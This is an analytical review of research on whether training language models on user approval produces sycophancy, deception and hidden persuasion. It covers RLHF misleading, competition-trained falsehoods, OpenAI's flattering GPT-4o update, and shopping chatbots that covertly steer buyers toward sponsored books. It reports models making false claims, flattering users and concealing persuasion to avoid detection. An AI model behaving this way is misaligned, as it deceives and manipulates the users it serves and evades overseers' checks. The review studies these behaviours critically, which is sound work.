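Wen and colleagues defend their design in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique. They say that cutting off long texts is common in training outside the richest companies, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model because real people don't have time to check long documents either. The second point reasonably describes hurried users. But their original paper didn't mention either feature, so a reader would have assumed that the model could have answered honestly and learned to mislead instead.

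The dispute shows how much the prediction depends on whether the model has a good honest alternative. In the original experiment, the model usually couldn't find the right answer, so it could improve only by arguing more convincingly. In the repaired version, it could find the right answer, and doing so earned more reward, like the honest improvement in the invented example at the start. Subtle deception should therefore be most common where a model can't do what the user wants, as when a booking system is down.

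### Competing for buyers, voters and readers

In both experiments so far, someone judged each reply by itself. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, instead trained models to win competitions between messages. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each item, 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between two messages, and training reinforced the one that most of them preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of both messages.

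The trained models usually beat the originals, but their largest advantage was only 7.5 percentage points above an even split. El and Zou then had GPT-4o count harmful messages. The table gives the percentages before and after training with text feedback.

| Harmful content | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about products | 0.91 → 1.27 | 2.28 → 2.60 |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.69 → 29.87 | 23.02 → 24.97 |
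| False claims in campaign statements | 5.70 → 7.23 | 5.08 → 6.41 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behavior in posts | 1.60 → 1.86 | 0.98 → 1.37 |
| False claims in posts | 1.66 → 4.79 | 7.78 → 5.53 |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to remain truthful. El and Zou emphasize the relative increases, which reach 188.6% for Qwen's posts, but most of the absolute changes are small. The link between deception and success isn't always clear. Qwen's false claims about products became more common, but its pitches won only slightly more often.

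Some of the new falsehoods would be very hard for an ordinary reader to notice. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. One post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, while the article gave it as at least 78. Simulated readers who saw only the messages couldn't check either claim.

Training made the campaign statements more conspicuous, although the same kind of training produced hidden falsehoods elsewhere. One original statement called the candidate a defender of the Constitution. In the versions written after training, the candidate opposed "the radical progressive left's assault" on it. This louder rhetoric won votes because many voters like it.

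The optimizer could have learned from text feedback what made people suspicious, but there's no sign that it consistently did. Adding text feedback to training on the audience's choices lowered the rate of false product claims from 1.43% to 1.27% for Qwen but raised it from 2.41% to 2.60% for Llama. El and Zou did not measure whether the false claims became harder to detect.

In a test with real people, participants chose the trained Llama model's product description over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). So training on a simulated audience can produce text that appeals to a real one, at least for electronics. Participants said which description would make them more likely to buy the product, but they didn't buy it, so they never found out whether the description was accurate.

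### From simulations to real products

Evidence from models trained on real users' reactions is scarcer and doesn't clearly show a shift toward subtler influence. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training models on the "Love Reactions" that chatbot users can give to messages. The trained models began to overuse phrases like "bye, sending love!", because such messages had often received this reaction. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with moderate optimization and to 2.8% with aggressive optimization, which also led the model to sometimes say "bye" repeatedly. This way of gaining approval is very conspicuous, and the developers limited it by giving the reactions less weight.

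Williams and colleagues note that some of the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something dangerous involved companies known to train on user feedback. One was Chai's developer, which had described training its chatbots for engagement. But De Freitas and colleagues later found that, of the commercial companion apps they audited, Chai resisted users' goodbyes least often. Training for engagement doesn't seem to produce every kind of manipulation, or perhaps Chai had changed its methods by then.

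Real users, unlike simulated ones, can also leave. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that some people who noticed sycophancy in ChatGPT stopped conversing with it and used it only for practical tasks. The company loses some engagement when this happens, but the training data may also lose these people's objections. Suppose that 30% of a therapy chatbot's users are gameable, and that two-thirds of the others get annoyed and stop rating it. Gameable users then make up 56% of those who still give ratings. With the ratings from Williams and colleagues' experiment, that is just enough for manipulating everyone to score better than the model's original behavior. Detection would then have encouraged blatant manipulation, because many of the users who detected it would have stopped giving ratings.

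The short conversations in these experiments probably matter too. Most of Williams and colleagues' simulated users sent only one or two messages. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the models did not become significantly more harmful. With better methods, long conversations would give a model more time to build trust or discover a weakness, but would also give users more time to notice the manipulation. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes training on predictions of several user behaviors over different periods instead of one immediate reaction, so methods that measure behavior over longer periods are becoming available.

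It is harder to say what stronger models would do. Williams and colleagues also found harmful behavior in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but those are far weaker than the models companies now offer. A stronger model should be better at inventing subtle tactics and recognizing gameable users. It should also be better at giving people what they asked for, which in the repaired story experiment was enough to make honesty a successful strategy. Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments with a leading model, or with real users' ratings and a check for subtler manipulation.

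Companies have much of the data needed to check whether users give lower ratings when they notice manipulation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) took rated conversations with Anthropic's Claude and compared the overall thumbs-up rate with the rate for those that might undermine users' control over their own beliefs and decisions. A similar study could compare ratings of conversations where users noticed manipulation with ratings of those where they missed it, though it would not show how a model would change if a company trained it on those ratings.

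To test whether detection pushes models toward subtler influence, researchers would have to vary how well users detect manipulation and train a model at each level. No published study seems to have done this, but the booking experiment could easily be adapted. Before giving a rating, some of the simulated users would learn that their booking had failed, and the researchers would raise the share of these users from one training run to the next.

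The existing ratings allow a rough estimate. Suppose a false confirmation is rated 8.28 by users who believe it and 1 by users who find out, while admitting the error is rated 2.91. If those were the only options, lying would score better on average until about 74% of users found out. If the model could also give a steering reply that nobody saw through and that was rated 6, that reply would outscore the lie once about 31% of users found out, and admitting the error would never score highest, however many users found out. The 6 is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If users disliked being talked out of a booking as much as they disliked hearing about an error, steering would score no better than admitting the error.

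## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with a version trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users complained that the new version flattered them absurdly, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company then published two accounts of what had gone wrong, which makes this the best-documented case of a company training a popular chatbot on real users' approval.

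### What changed in training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of the two accounts, explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on ratings from ChatGPT users, changed the chatbot's memory and used more recent data.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

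An invented example shows how changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together. Suppose a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than a candid reply on the main signal but 2 points higher on user approval. If approval makes up 20% of the total reward, the candid reply scores 0.4 points higher overall. If a second change raises approval's share to 40%, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher, though neither change alone would have put it ahead.

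For the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that OpenAI's teams reached a similar conclusion, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But OpenAI published neither the weighting it used nor a comparison with a model trained without user ratings, so outsiders can't check how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

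### Why OpenAI released it

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of prompts that tested its personality and skills such as math and coding. The results generally looked good, but none of these tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged it and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

OpenAI also ran A/B tests of several candidate versions, and the winner was one that staff called HH. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. Flattery therefore did well on return visits as well as on immediate reactions. Checking whether users return the next day takes longer than counting thumbs-ups, but it was apparently still too soon to detect whatever annoyance the flattery caused.

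The only warnings came from people who had talked with the model at length. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI says no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, managers gave the test results more weight than the testers' impressions.

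| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late March | OpenAI releases an earlier update, known internally as GG |
| April 24–25 | OpenAI releases HH to all users |
| April 27 | OpenAI decides to withdraw HH and changes ChatGPT's standing instructions as a stopgap |
| April 28 | OpenAI begins to restore GG, which takes about a day |
| April 29 | OpenAI publishes its first account |
| May 2 | OpenAI publishes its second account |

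### What the complaints caught

Complaints began immediately. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". When another pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, the chatbot answered, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger", according to the newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying", as Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*.

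Both of these users were testing the chatbot and already knew what a sensible answer would be. Flattery is harder to recognize for someone with a sincere business plan, because the praise might be deserved. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, which examined 3,600 Reddit posts and their comments from the second half of 2025, found that people often recognized sycophancy by stock phrases such as "Perfect" or "Fantastic". Others submitted ideas they knew to be weak, compared ChatGPT with other sources, or noticed that it reversed itself when they reworded a question. Those methods can catch subtler sycophancy, but they take effort or luck.

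Users' memories were also unreliable. One person on Reddit remembered the April version as objective and thought ChatGPT had become too agreeable only after May, nearly the reverse of what happened.

It isn't clear why HH did so well in testing and so badly in public. Perhaps most users liked it both times, and the complaints came from a vocal minority. People may also stop enjoying a compliment once they hear it every day or see screenshots of strangers receiving the same one. In its first account, OpenAI leaned toward repetition as the explanation. It said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The company has not released users' ratings from the days after the launch, which would show whether ordinary users turned against the model too.

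GG, the version that replaced HH, was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that the "last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too flattering. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at math, science and coding than older versions, and made it the default again. So after users complained, the rollback removed the most conspicuous flattery but left a milder form in place. This partly fits the prediction, but people chose a version that already existed, for reasons unrelated to how well it hid its flattery, and no optimizer searched for a subtler tactic.

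The milder version attracted much less protest, but it may still have been harmful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries counted almost 50 people who had a mental health crisis while they were talking with ChatGPT. Nine of them ended up in the hospital, and three died. The count doesn't establish how many of these crises sycophancy caused, or which version was involved. But one of the first warnings, in March, was a flood of admiring emails to Altman and other leaders from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

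### Approval without obvious flattery

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied a quieter behavior than overt praise, in which a model endorses what the user has done. The researchers tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The comparable human figure is zero only because the researchers picked posts that Reddit users had condemned.

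In their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, so this kind of sycophancy was common well before the April update.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then measured how such endorsement affects people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a single reply, which either took their side or told them they were wrong. The second experiment also varied whether participants believed a human or an AI had written the reply. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed it to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

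The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were after the sycophantic replies, on roughly seven-point scales. All the differences are statistically significant.

| | Imagined dispute | Imagined dispute, human or AI author | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Thought they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Were willing to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
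| Would seek advice from the same source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trusted the source's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Rated the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. After critical replies, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% after sycophantic ones.

These results support the possibility that influence persists because users like it. Optimizing for ratings, trust or return visits would favor the sycophantic model in each case.

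However, these experiments compared the sycophantic model with one that condemned the user. People may just prefer approval to disapproval, and a balanced reply might have done nearly as well as the sycophantic one. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often interpreted "neutral" replies as approval. The conflicts in the live chats were also ambiguous, so the critical model's replies were probably unfair to some participants.

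The researchers also didn't directly ask whether participants recognized the sycophancy. The closest evidence is participants' written impressions of the AI. About 7% of those who received sycophantic replies described it as objective, fair or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who received critical ones. So the sycophantic AI didn't strike people as noticeably more biased, but more than nine in ten in both groups didn't mention the subject. Each participant also saw only one kind of reply, so had nothing to compare it with.

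In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) did give people a comparison. They asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to fix faulty models with help from two chatbots. One chatbot validated the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them. The researchers designed the two to behave alike otherwise, with no extra flattery from the first. Students corrected fewer misconceptions and did worse at the task with the validating chatbot. Yet 71% said they noticed no difference, and on average the students rated both chatbots equally helpful and reliable.

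The study is small, and beginners are especially likely to miss bad advice. Still, it suggests that people complained about GPT-4o largely because of its gushing style. A chatbot that agreed with people's mistakes in an ordinary tone might have drawn few complaints.

An optimizer may lose very little influence by dropping that tone. In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, half of the replies sounded like a close friend and half sounded neutral and machine-like. This difference had no significant effect on how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. Warmth isn't the same as lavish praise, but if praise is equally unimportant, the break-even penalty would be close to zero, and even mild annoyance at praise would make plain agreement the better choice.

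### Less sycophancy, or only less obvious sycophancy

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to delay launches over problems with a model's behavior, even if A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release.

OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, came out in August 2025. During training, OpenAI scored its replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the model with the most recent GPT-4o. On a fixed set of test prompts, the sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 to 0.052. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

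These figures are good evidence that the kind of sycophancy OpenAI measures became much rarer, but they can't show whether subtler kinds did too. OpenAI didn't define sycophancy in the card or state how well its scoring detected quiet agreement. Because OpenAI had also trained the model to score well, the model could have improved partly by avoiding whatever the scoring detected.

Suppose a test catches 90% of blatantly sycophantic replies but only 20% of subtle ones. The numbers below are invented and are per 10,000 replies.

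| | Blatant | Subtle | Actual total | Caught by the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| After, if both kinds decline | 310 | 155 | 465 | 310 |
| After, if sycophancy becomes subtler | 100 | 1,100 | 1,200 | 310 |

Both outcomes would appear as a 69% reduction, but sycophancy falls by that much only in the first. In the second, it falls by only 20%, and the subtle kind more than doubles.

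When GPT-5 came out, Mowshowitz (2025) argued in *GPT-5s Are Alive* that penalizing obvious sycophancy while rewarding the effective kind produces a "deceptively" sycophantic AI, much as people learn to hide their flattery when others object to it. He thought that making GPT-4o's intense flattery subtler was an improvement in the short term but wouldn't work in the long run. In a follow-up post, he judged that GPT-5's sycophancy had improved but "still isn't great".

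His argument holds only if OpenAI kept rewarding user approval, and the company hasn't said how much weight, if any, approval had in training GPT-5 itself. It does say that the system that chooses a GPT-5 model for each question learns partly from which responses users prefer.

In an independent test reported in their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4o and GPT-5 continue the conversations from the live experiment. Both endorsed participants' actions at rates much closer to the deliberately sycophantic model's than to the critical model's. If this result holds generally, GPT-5 flatters much less than GPT-4o but still tends to take the user's side, which would make it less obviously sycophantic without any new tactic. But another model had begun the conversations, and its replies may have influenced those of GPT-4o and GPT-5.

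Some Reddit users kept complaining after GPT-5 was released. One user with health anxiety said that the model agreed with everything and supplied illness statistics that made the anxiety worse. This user objected to the lack of pushback rather than to praise, so users do sometimes notice subtler forms of sycophancy.

Results are difficult to compare across studies because researchers define sycophancy differently. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists four definitions: agreeing with false claims, endorsing users' actions in personal conflicts, supporting their political views, and failing to question how they describe a situation. A model could improve on one and get worse on another.

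OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an October update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, that reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. OpenAI also added tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot, which is closer to the harm that admiring users would never report. But OpenAI was again judging the model by OpenAI's own standards, and none of these published measurements can show whether sycophancy declined or became less obvious.

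### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, it removed the older models from ChatGPT. Surge AI, a company that runs human evaluations of AI models, describes an immediate backlash from people who found GPT-4o more personable and GPT-5 stiff and robotic. Some told OpenAI they felt they had lost a friend. According to Mowshowitz's first post, OpenAI soon dealt with complaints about losing access to older models.

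OpenAI also announced that GPT-5 would become "warmer and friendlier" because users had found it too formal, according to a post on its developer forum, *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*. ChatGPT would now make small remarks such as "Good question" or "Great start", which OpenAI distinguished from flattery. Its internal tests found no rise in sycophancy. The post complains that "Great question!" was already turning up in replies.

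Complaints led OpenAI to remove praise in April and to put some back in August, in a form mild enough that its tests showed no change. A pleasant remark about a question is hardly manipulation, but the episode shows how a company could arrive at subtle flattery by trying to satisfy both users who object to praise they find excessive and users who object when there is none.

The protesters may have missed GPT-4o's warmth more than its readiness to agree with them, and a company could in principle offer warmth without the agreement. But the Reddit study found that people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often sought affirmation itself for emotional support. For these users the detection penalty is negative, since they know that the chatbot is affirming them and would complain if it stopped.

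OpenAI was under commercial pressure to make ChatGPT appealing. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also let people choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly". This choice may serve users better than a single default, but it also separates those who dislike flattery from those who enjoy it. Complaints could then fall even if the users who enjoy flattery received as much as before.

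## Shopping assistants that promote sponsored products

A shopping assistant's influence is easier to measure than a flattering chatbot's, because researchers can count what people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compared chatbots that promoted certain products vigorously with chatbots instructed to do so without users noticing. The comparison gives a direct estimate of how much influence a model loses by being subtle.

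### Choosing an ebook

In early 2026, 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks each picked one from a catalog of 5,495 real titles, expecting to receive it after the study. The software secretly made a random fifth of the books it showed "sponsored", so people choosing blindly would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Participants used one of five versions of the shop:

- In the search version, an ordinary results page listed the sponsored books first.
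- In the neutral chat, a chatbot showed five books at a time with their catalog descriptions, usually with the sponsored one first.
- In the hard sell, the chatbot wrote its own descriptions and had instructions to "strongly nudge" people toward the sponsored book.
- The labeled hard sell added a "Sponsored" label and a warning that the chatbot would promote some products.
- In the soft sell, the chatbot had to nudge people toward the sponsored book without raising suspicion.

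The chatbots ran on five leading models of the time: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235B. Neither the unlabeled hard sell nor the soft sell was honest, because both forbade the chatbot to reveal that any book was sponsored. In the soft sell, the chatbot also hid that it was trying to persuade users.

| | Search | Neutral chat | Hard sell | Labeled hard sell | Soft sell |
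|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a sponsored book | 22.4% | 26.8% | 61.2% | 55.5% | 40.7% |
| Noticed any bias | 11.7% | 10.7% | 22.3% | 39.9% | 14.6% |
| Detection score | 2.9% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 35.1% | 9.5% |
| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.16 | 4.16 | 4.03 | 4.08 |
| Kept the book instead of taking $1 | 33.1% | 30.3% | 37.6% | 38.7% | 38.2% |
| Change after learning the truth (points) | −1.2 | −3.2 | −5.2 | −5.0 | −5.2 |

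What the chatbot said had a large effect on whether people chose sponsored books, while listing those books first made little difference in search or in chat. Even the soft sell led nearly twice as many people to choose a sponsored book as search did. Each group had about 400 people. The hard-sell group took part in a separate study about three weeks before the soft-sell group, but the researchers recruited both groups the same way.

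### How many people noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked out the books they thought the system had favored. The detection score is the average share of those picks that were sponsored, counting people who noticed nothing as zero. It is low mainly because few people noticed any bias. Among those who did, 80% of picks were correct for the hard sell and 68% for the soft sell.

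The share of people who noticed any bias is a better measure of detection, but it includes false alarms. Nearly 12% of people reported bias in the search version, and the books they named were sponsored only slightly more often than chance would predict. Compared with the search version, the share who noticed bias was 10.6 percentage points higher with the hard sell and 3.0 points higher with the soft sell. Given the size of the groups, the true difference for the soft sell could be zero.

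The question may also have missed some people. In the labeled version, everyone had read a warning and seen the labels, yet only 39.9% reported any bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest people may have registered the label without connecting it to the chatbot's recommendations. Some may also have thought a promotion the shop had announced didn't count as bias.

The label is the best evidence in the experiment on whether noticing weakens the influence. It raised noticing by 17.6 points but lowered sponsored choices by only 5.7, a drop that could be due to chance. Even the largest drop compatible with the data, about 12.6 points, would be a third of the increase in sponsored choices that the hard sell produced over search. In the British experiment, disclosing a campaign chatbot's intent halved its influence, but people there read the chatbot's instructions. Shoppers who see a label learn only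 that somebody paid to promote a product. They have to work out for themselves that the chatbot's praise for it, and its lukewarm remarks about everything else, are part of that promotion. A few of the models presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

### What concealment cost the seller

Compared with the hard sell, the soft sell gave up 20.5 points of sponsored choices and avoided 7.7 points of noticing. The break-even penalty is therefore

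20.5 / 7.7 ≈ 2.7 sponsored choices

The soft sell scores better only if the seller's penalty for each person who notices is above the break-even level. The estimate of that level is rough, because the 7.7 could plausibly range from about 2 to 13, which would put the break-even penalty between roughly 1.6 and 8.5.

The 61.2% already reflects anyone who noticed the chatbot's manipulation and refused the sponsored book, so the penalty for being detected would have to come from those customers' later purchases or from other customers they warn.

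Losing a regular customer can be costly, but the hard sell's advantage repeats with each purchase by the customers who stay. The table below shows the average number of sponsored choices per customer after several purchases. The averages rest on three assumptions: customers have the same chance of noticing at each purchase (10.6% for the hard sell and 3.0% for the soft sell, excluding false alarms), they leave only because they notice, and the neutral chat drives nobody away.

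| Purchases | Neutral chat | Hard sell, all who notice leave | Soft sell, all who notice leave | Hard sell, half leave | Soft sell, half leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 12 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 4.2 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 24 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| 36 | 9.6 | 5.7 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 11.4 |

If every customer who notices the persuasion leaves, the soft sell overtakes the hard sell at the 13th purchase, and the neutral chat overtakes the soft sell at about the 31st. If only half of them leave, the soft sell overtakes the hard sell at the 26th purchase. A shop that compared the versions over a few purchases would keep the hard sell. A shop that compared them over several years might keep the soft sell or drop persuasion altogether, depending on how many customers leave.

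The finding that the neutral chat eventually wins is the least certain of these results. If the true rate at which users notice the soft sell is zero, nobody leaves because of it, and the neutral chat never catches up.

### When the researchers revealed the truth

How many people would leave is unknown, but the experiment measured one reaction to being steered. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. The books cost $7.40 on average, but two-thirds of participants took the dollar, so they must not have wanted their books very much. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again.

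In the hard-sell group of 404 people, 26 gave up their book for the dollar and five did the opposite. The net loss was about 5 sales per 100 people, or roughly a seventh of the group's sales. This average includes participants who had picked an unsponsored book and had less to regret, so the reaction was probably stronger among people who had followed the chatbot's advice.

This reaction is far too weak to make concealment worthwhile. If people who chose sponsored books kept them as often as everyone else did, the break-even penalty of 2.7 sponsored choices equals about one completed sale for each person who notices. Full disclosure reduced sales by about a twentieth of a sale per person. But a real customer could also stop using the shop, which a choice between a book and a dollar doesn't measure.

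Salvi and colleagues interpret the drop as reactance, but it could equally be a calm reassessment, since people had just learned that the praise they relied on was unreliable. Participants didn't rate their anger, so the study can't distinguish between the two explanations. There was also a 3.2-point drop for the neutral chat, which contained no praise, so part of the effect may come from learning that the study had involved deception.

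Sales fell by the same proportion whether people learned that the chatbot had steered them blatantly or discreetly, so discreet steering apparently put them off no more than blatant steering did.

### Less selling instead of better hiding

Concealment reduced influence and detection by about the same proportion. Compared with search, the hard sell increased sponsored choices by 38.8 points and had a detection score of 17.9, or 0.46 points of detection per point of influence. The soft sell increased sponsored choices by 18.3 points and had a detection score of 9.5, or 0.52 points of detection per point of influence.

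The models seem to have become harder to detect mostly by selling less. A seller could have got almost the same result as the soft sell without concealing the promotion any better. If a chatbot gave 40% of shoppers the hard sell and the other 60% neutral descriptions, about 40.6% of all shoppers would choose a sponsored book, and the detection score would be about 9.3%. With the soft sell, the figures were 40.7% and 9.5%.

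Judging by the share of people who noticed any bias, the soft sell looks somewhat better at influencing people without being noticed. After subtracting the levels in the search version, noticing fell by about 70%, while influence fell by only about half. But that calculation relies on the uncertain 3.0 points.

Salvi and colleagues defined eleven strategies, six that promote a book and five that talk it down, and had three language models check every chatbot description for them. They counted a strategy only when all three models agreed. In the hard sell, superlatives and emotional language were 96 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for the others. The chatbots also more often tied sponsored books to the user's tastes (by 65 points), made flattering claims about their reception that nobody could check (43 points), and cited their popularity (33 points). Claims that contradicted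 the catalog were rare, with a difference of 3 points.

The chatbots also undersold unsponsored books. They attached caveats to these books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones (the coding guide's example is "it has its moments, but it's not for everyone") and gave them flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. A sponsored book got 67 more words than an unsponsored one.

Talking down the alternatives was more closely linked to sponsored choices than praising the sponsored books. The researchers estimated how much more likely a sponsored choice became when a chatbot went from treating all books alike to using a strategy entirely in the sponsor's favor. The increase was 21 percentage points for caveats about the alternatives, 19 for flat descriptions of them and 12 for personal appeals. Superlatives showed no clear effect, but nearly every conversation contained them,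 so there was little to compare. The models chose their strategies to suit the conversation, and some of those conversations might have ended in a sponsored choice anyway.

These techniques seem well suited to an optimizer that has to avoid detection. Most people recognize "an absolute masterpiece" as a sales pitch, but a dull description of a rival book is suspicious only to someone who knows the book deserves a better one. This is a guess, because the study did not test which strategies people noticed.

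The soft-sell chatbots lost much of this advantage. The gap in flat descriptions fell from 42 points to 8, while the gap in caveats fell only from 55 to 38. This was partly because the researchers instructed the soft-sell chatbots to write descriptions of similar length for all books. The gap in personal appeals fell from 65 points to 33. Changes in the eleven strategies and in measures of writing style statistically accounted for over 90% of the soft sell's lost influence.

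### What training might change

These models followed a written instruction. They weren't trained to be subtle and never learned which phrases made shoppers suspicious, so the experiment shows that they can conceal persuasion, but not that users' detection would push them to do it.

A model trained on shoppers' reactions might find a better trade-off, for example by dropping the superlatives but keeping the faint praise for competitors. Differences between the five models suggest some room for improvement. When told to be subtle, Gemini 3 Pro got 50.6% of people to choose a sponsored book, down from 62.5% in the hard sell. DeepSeek v3.2's rate fell from 64.2% to 28.7%. If the share of people who noticed fell by the average 7.7 points for both models, the break-even penalty would be about 1.5 sponsored choices for Gemini and 4.6 for DeepSeek. But each model's rates come from only about 80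 people per condition, and the differences between models weren't significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

It is less clear why training would make an assistant subtler. A model rewarded only for sponsored choices would learn the hard sell. Adding satisfaction ratings to the reward would hardly change that, since people rated the hard sell as highly as the neutral chat and slightly above the soft sell. The three groups also did not differ significantly in how confident they were that their book was a good fit. Training would favor subtlety only if the shop also counted customers who leave or directly penalized recognizable sales talk.

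Repeated use might change this. Salvi and colleagues point out that people may become more skeptical of the assistant or trust it more. Their participants also chose a free book, and a shopper spending hundreds of dollars might read the descriptions more carefully. But real advertisers would promote products that suit the customer, which should make both kinds of persuasion more effective.

### A chatbot that slipped ads into its answers

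An assistant can also advertise to people who aren't shopping. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 179 people did everyday tasks with one of three chatbots. One was ordinary, one worked undisclosed ads into its answers, and one labeled its sponsored suggestions. Participants didn't know the study was about advertising. When asked for a diet and exercise plan, for instance, the chatbot with undisclosed ads would recommend a particular calorie-tracking app as if the advice were impartial.

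In the experiment described in *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), between 67% and 88% of participants, depending on the group, noticed products or brands in the chatbot's answers, but fewer realized that these were advertising. One said the chatbot seemed to be "just giving suggestions". About half of the participants whose chatbot labeled its ads missed the "sponsored" icon.

Tang and Shin report that ads made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse at many tasks, yet many users preferred the answers with ads and found them friendlier and more helpful. An optimizer that learned from those preferences would have kept the ads. Many of the users who preferred these answers may not have known they were reading ads, so their preference doesn't show that people like being advertised to.

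The study is small, and much of its evidence comes from participants' own accounts of how much the chatbot influenced their decisions. The models it tested are also old. Participants trusted GPT-4o and its ads more than the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo and its ads, which suggests that more capable models could be more effective at advertising.

### Ads in commercial chatbots

Tang and Shin report that Microsoft has run ads in its chatbot since 2023 and that Google has experimented with them. Meta uses people's conversations with its AI to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, and by October its ads reached 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

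OpenAI's ads have so far been very different from a hard sell. According to its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, adults on the free plan and the low-cost Go plan may see an ad below a response, labeled and visibly separate from the text. The company is also testing image ads that appear while ChatGPT generates a picture. Advertisers can't change ChatGPT's answers, and by default the chatbot has no access to the ads. EconoTimes reports that the system that selects ads uses a language model to interpret the conversation, but runs separately from the one that writes the replies.

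If this separation holds, sponsors can't use the caveats and faint praise that seemed to matter most in the ebook experiment. But outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's word that it does. The separation doesn't remove every incentive to influence users, because longer conversations leave more places for ads, although OpenAI says it doesn't optimize for time spent.

This system already has an optimizer, which works on the ads. In May, OpenAI introduced payment per click and tools that track purchases after a click (*New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). OpenAI says a click may be "a meaningful signal that an ad was relevant", but people also click on misleading ads. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August, most campaigns either paid per click or optimized for outcomes.

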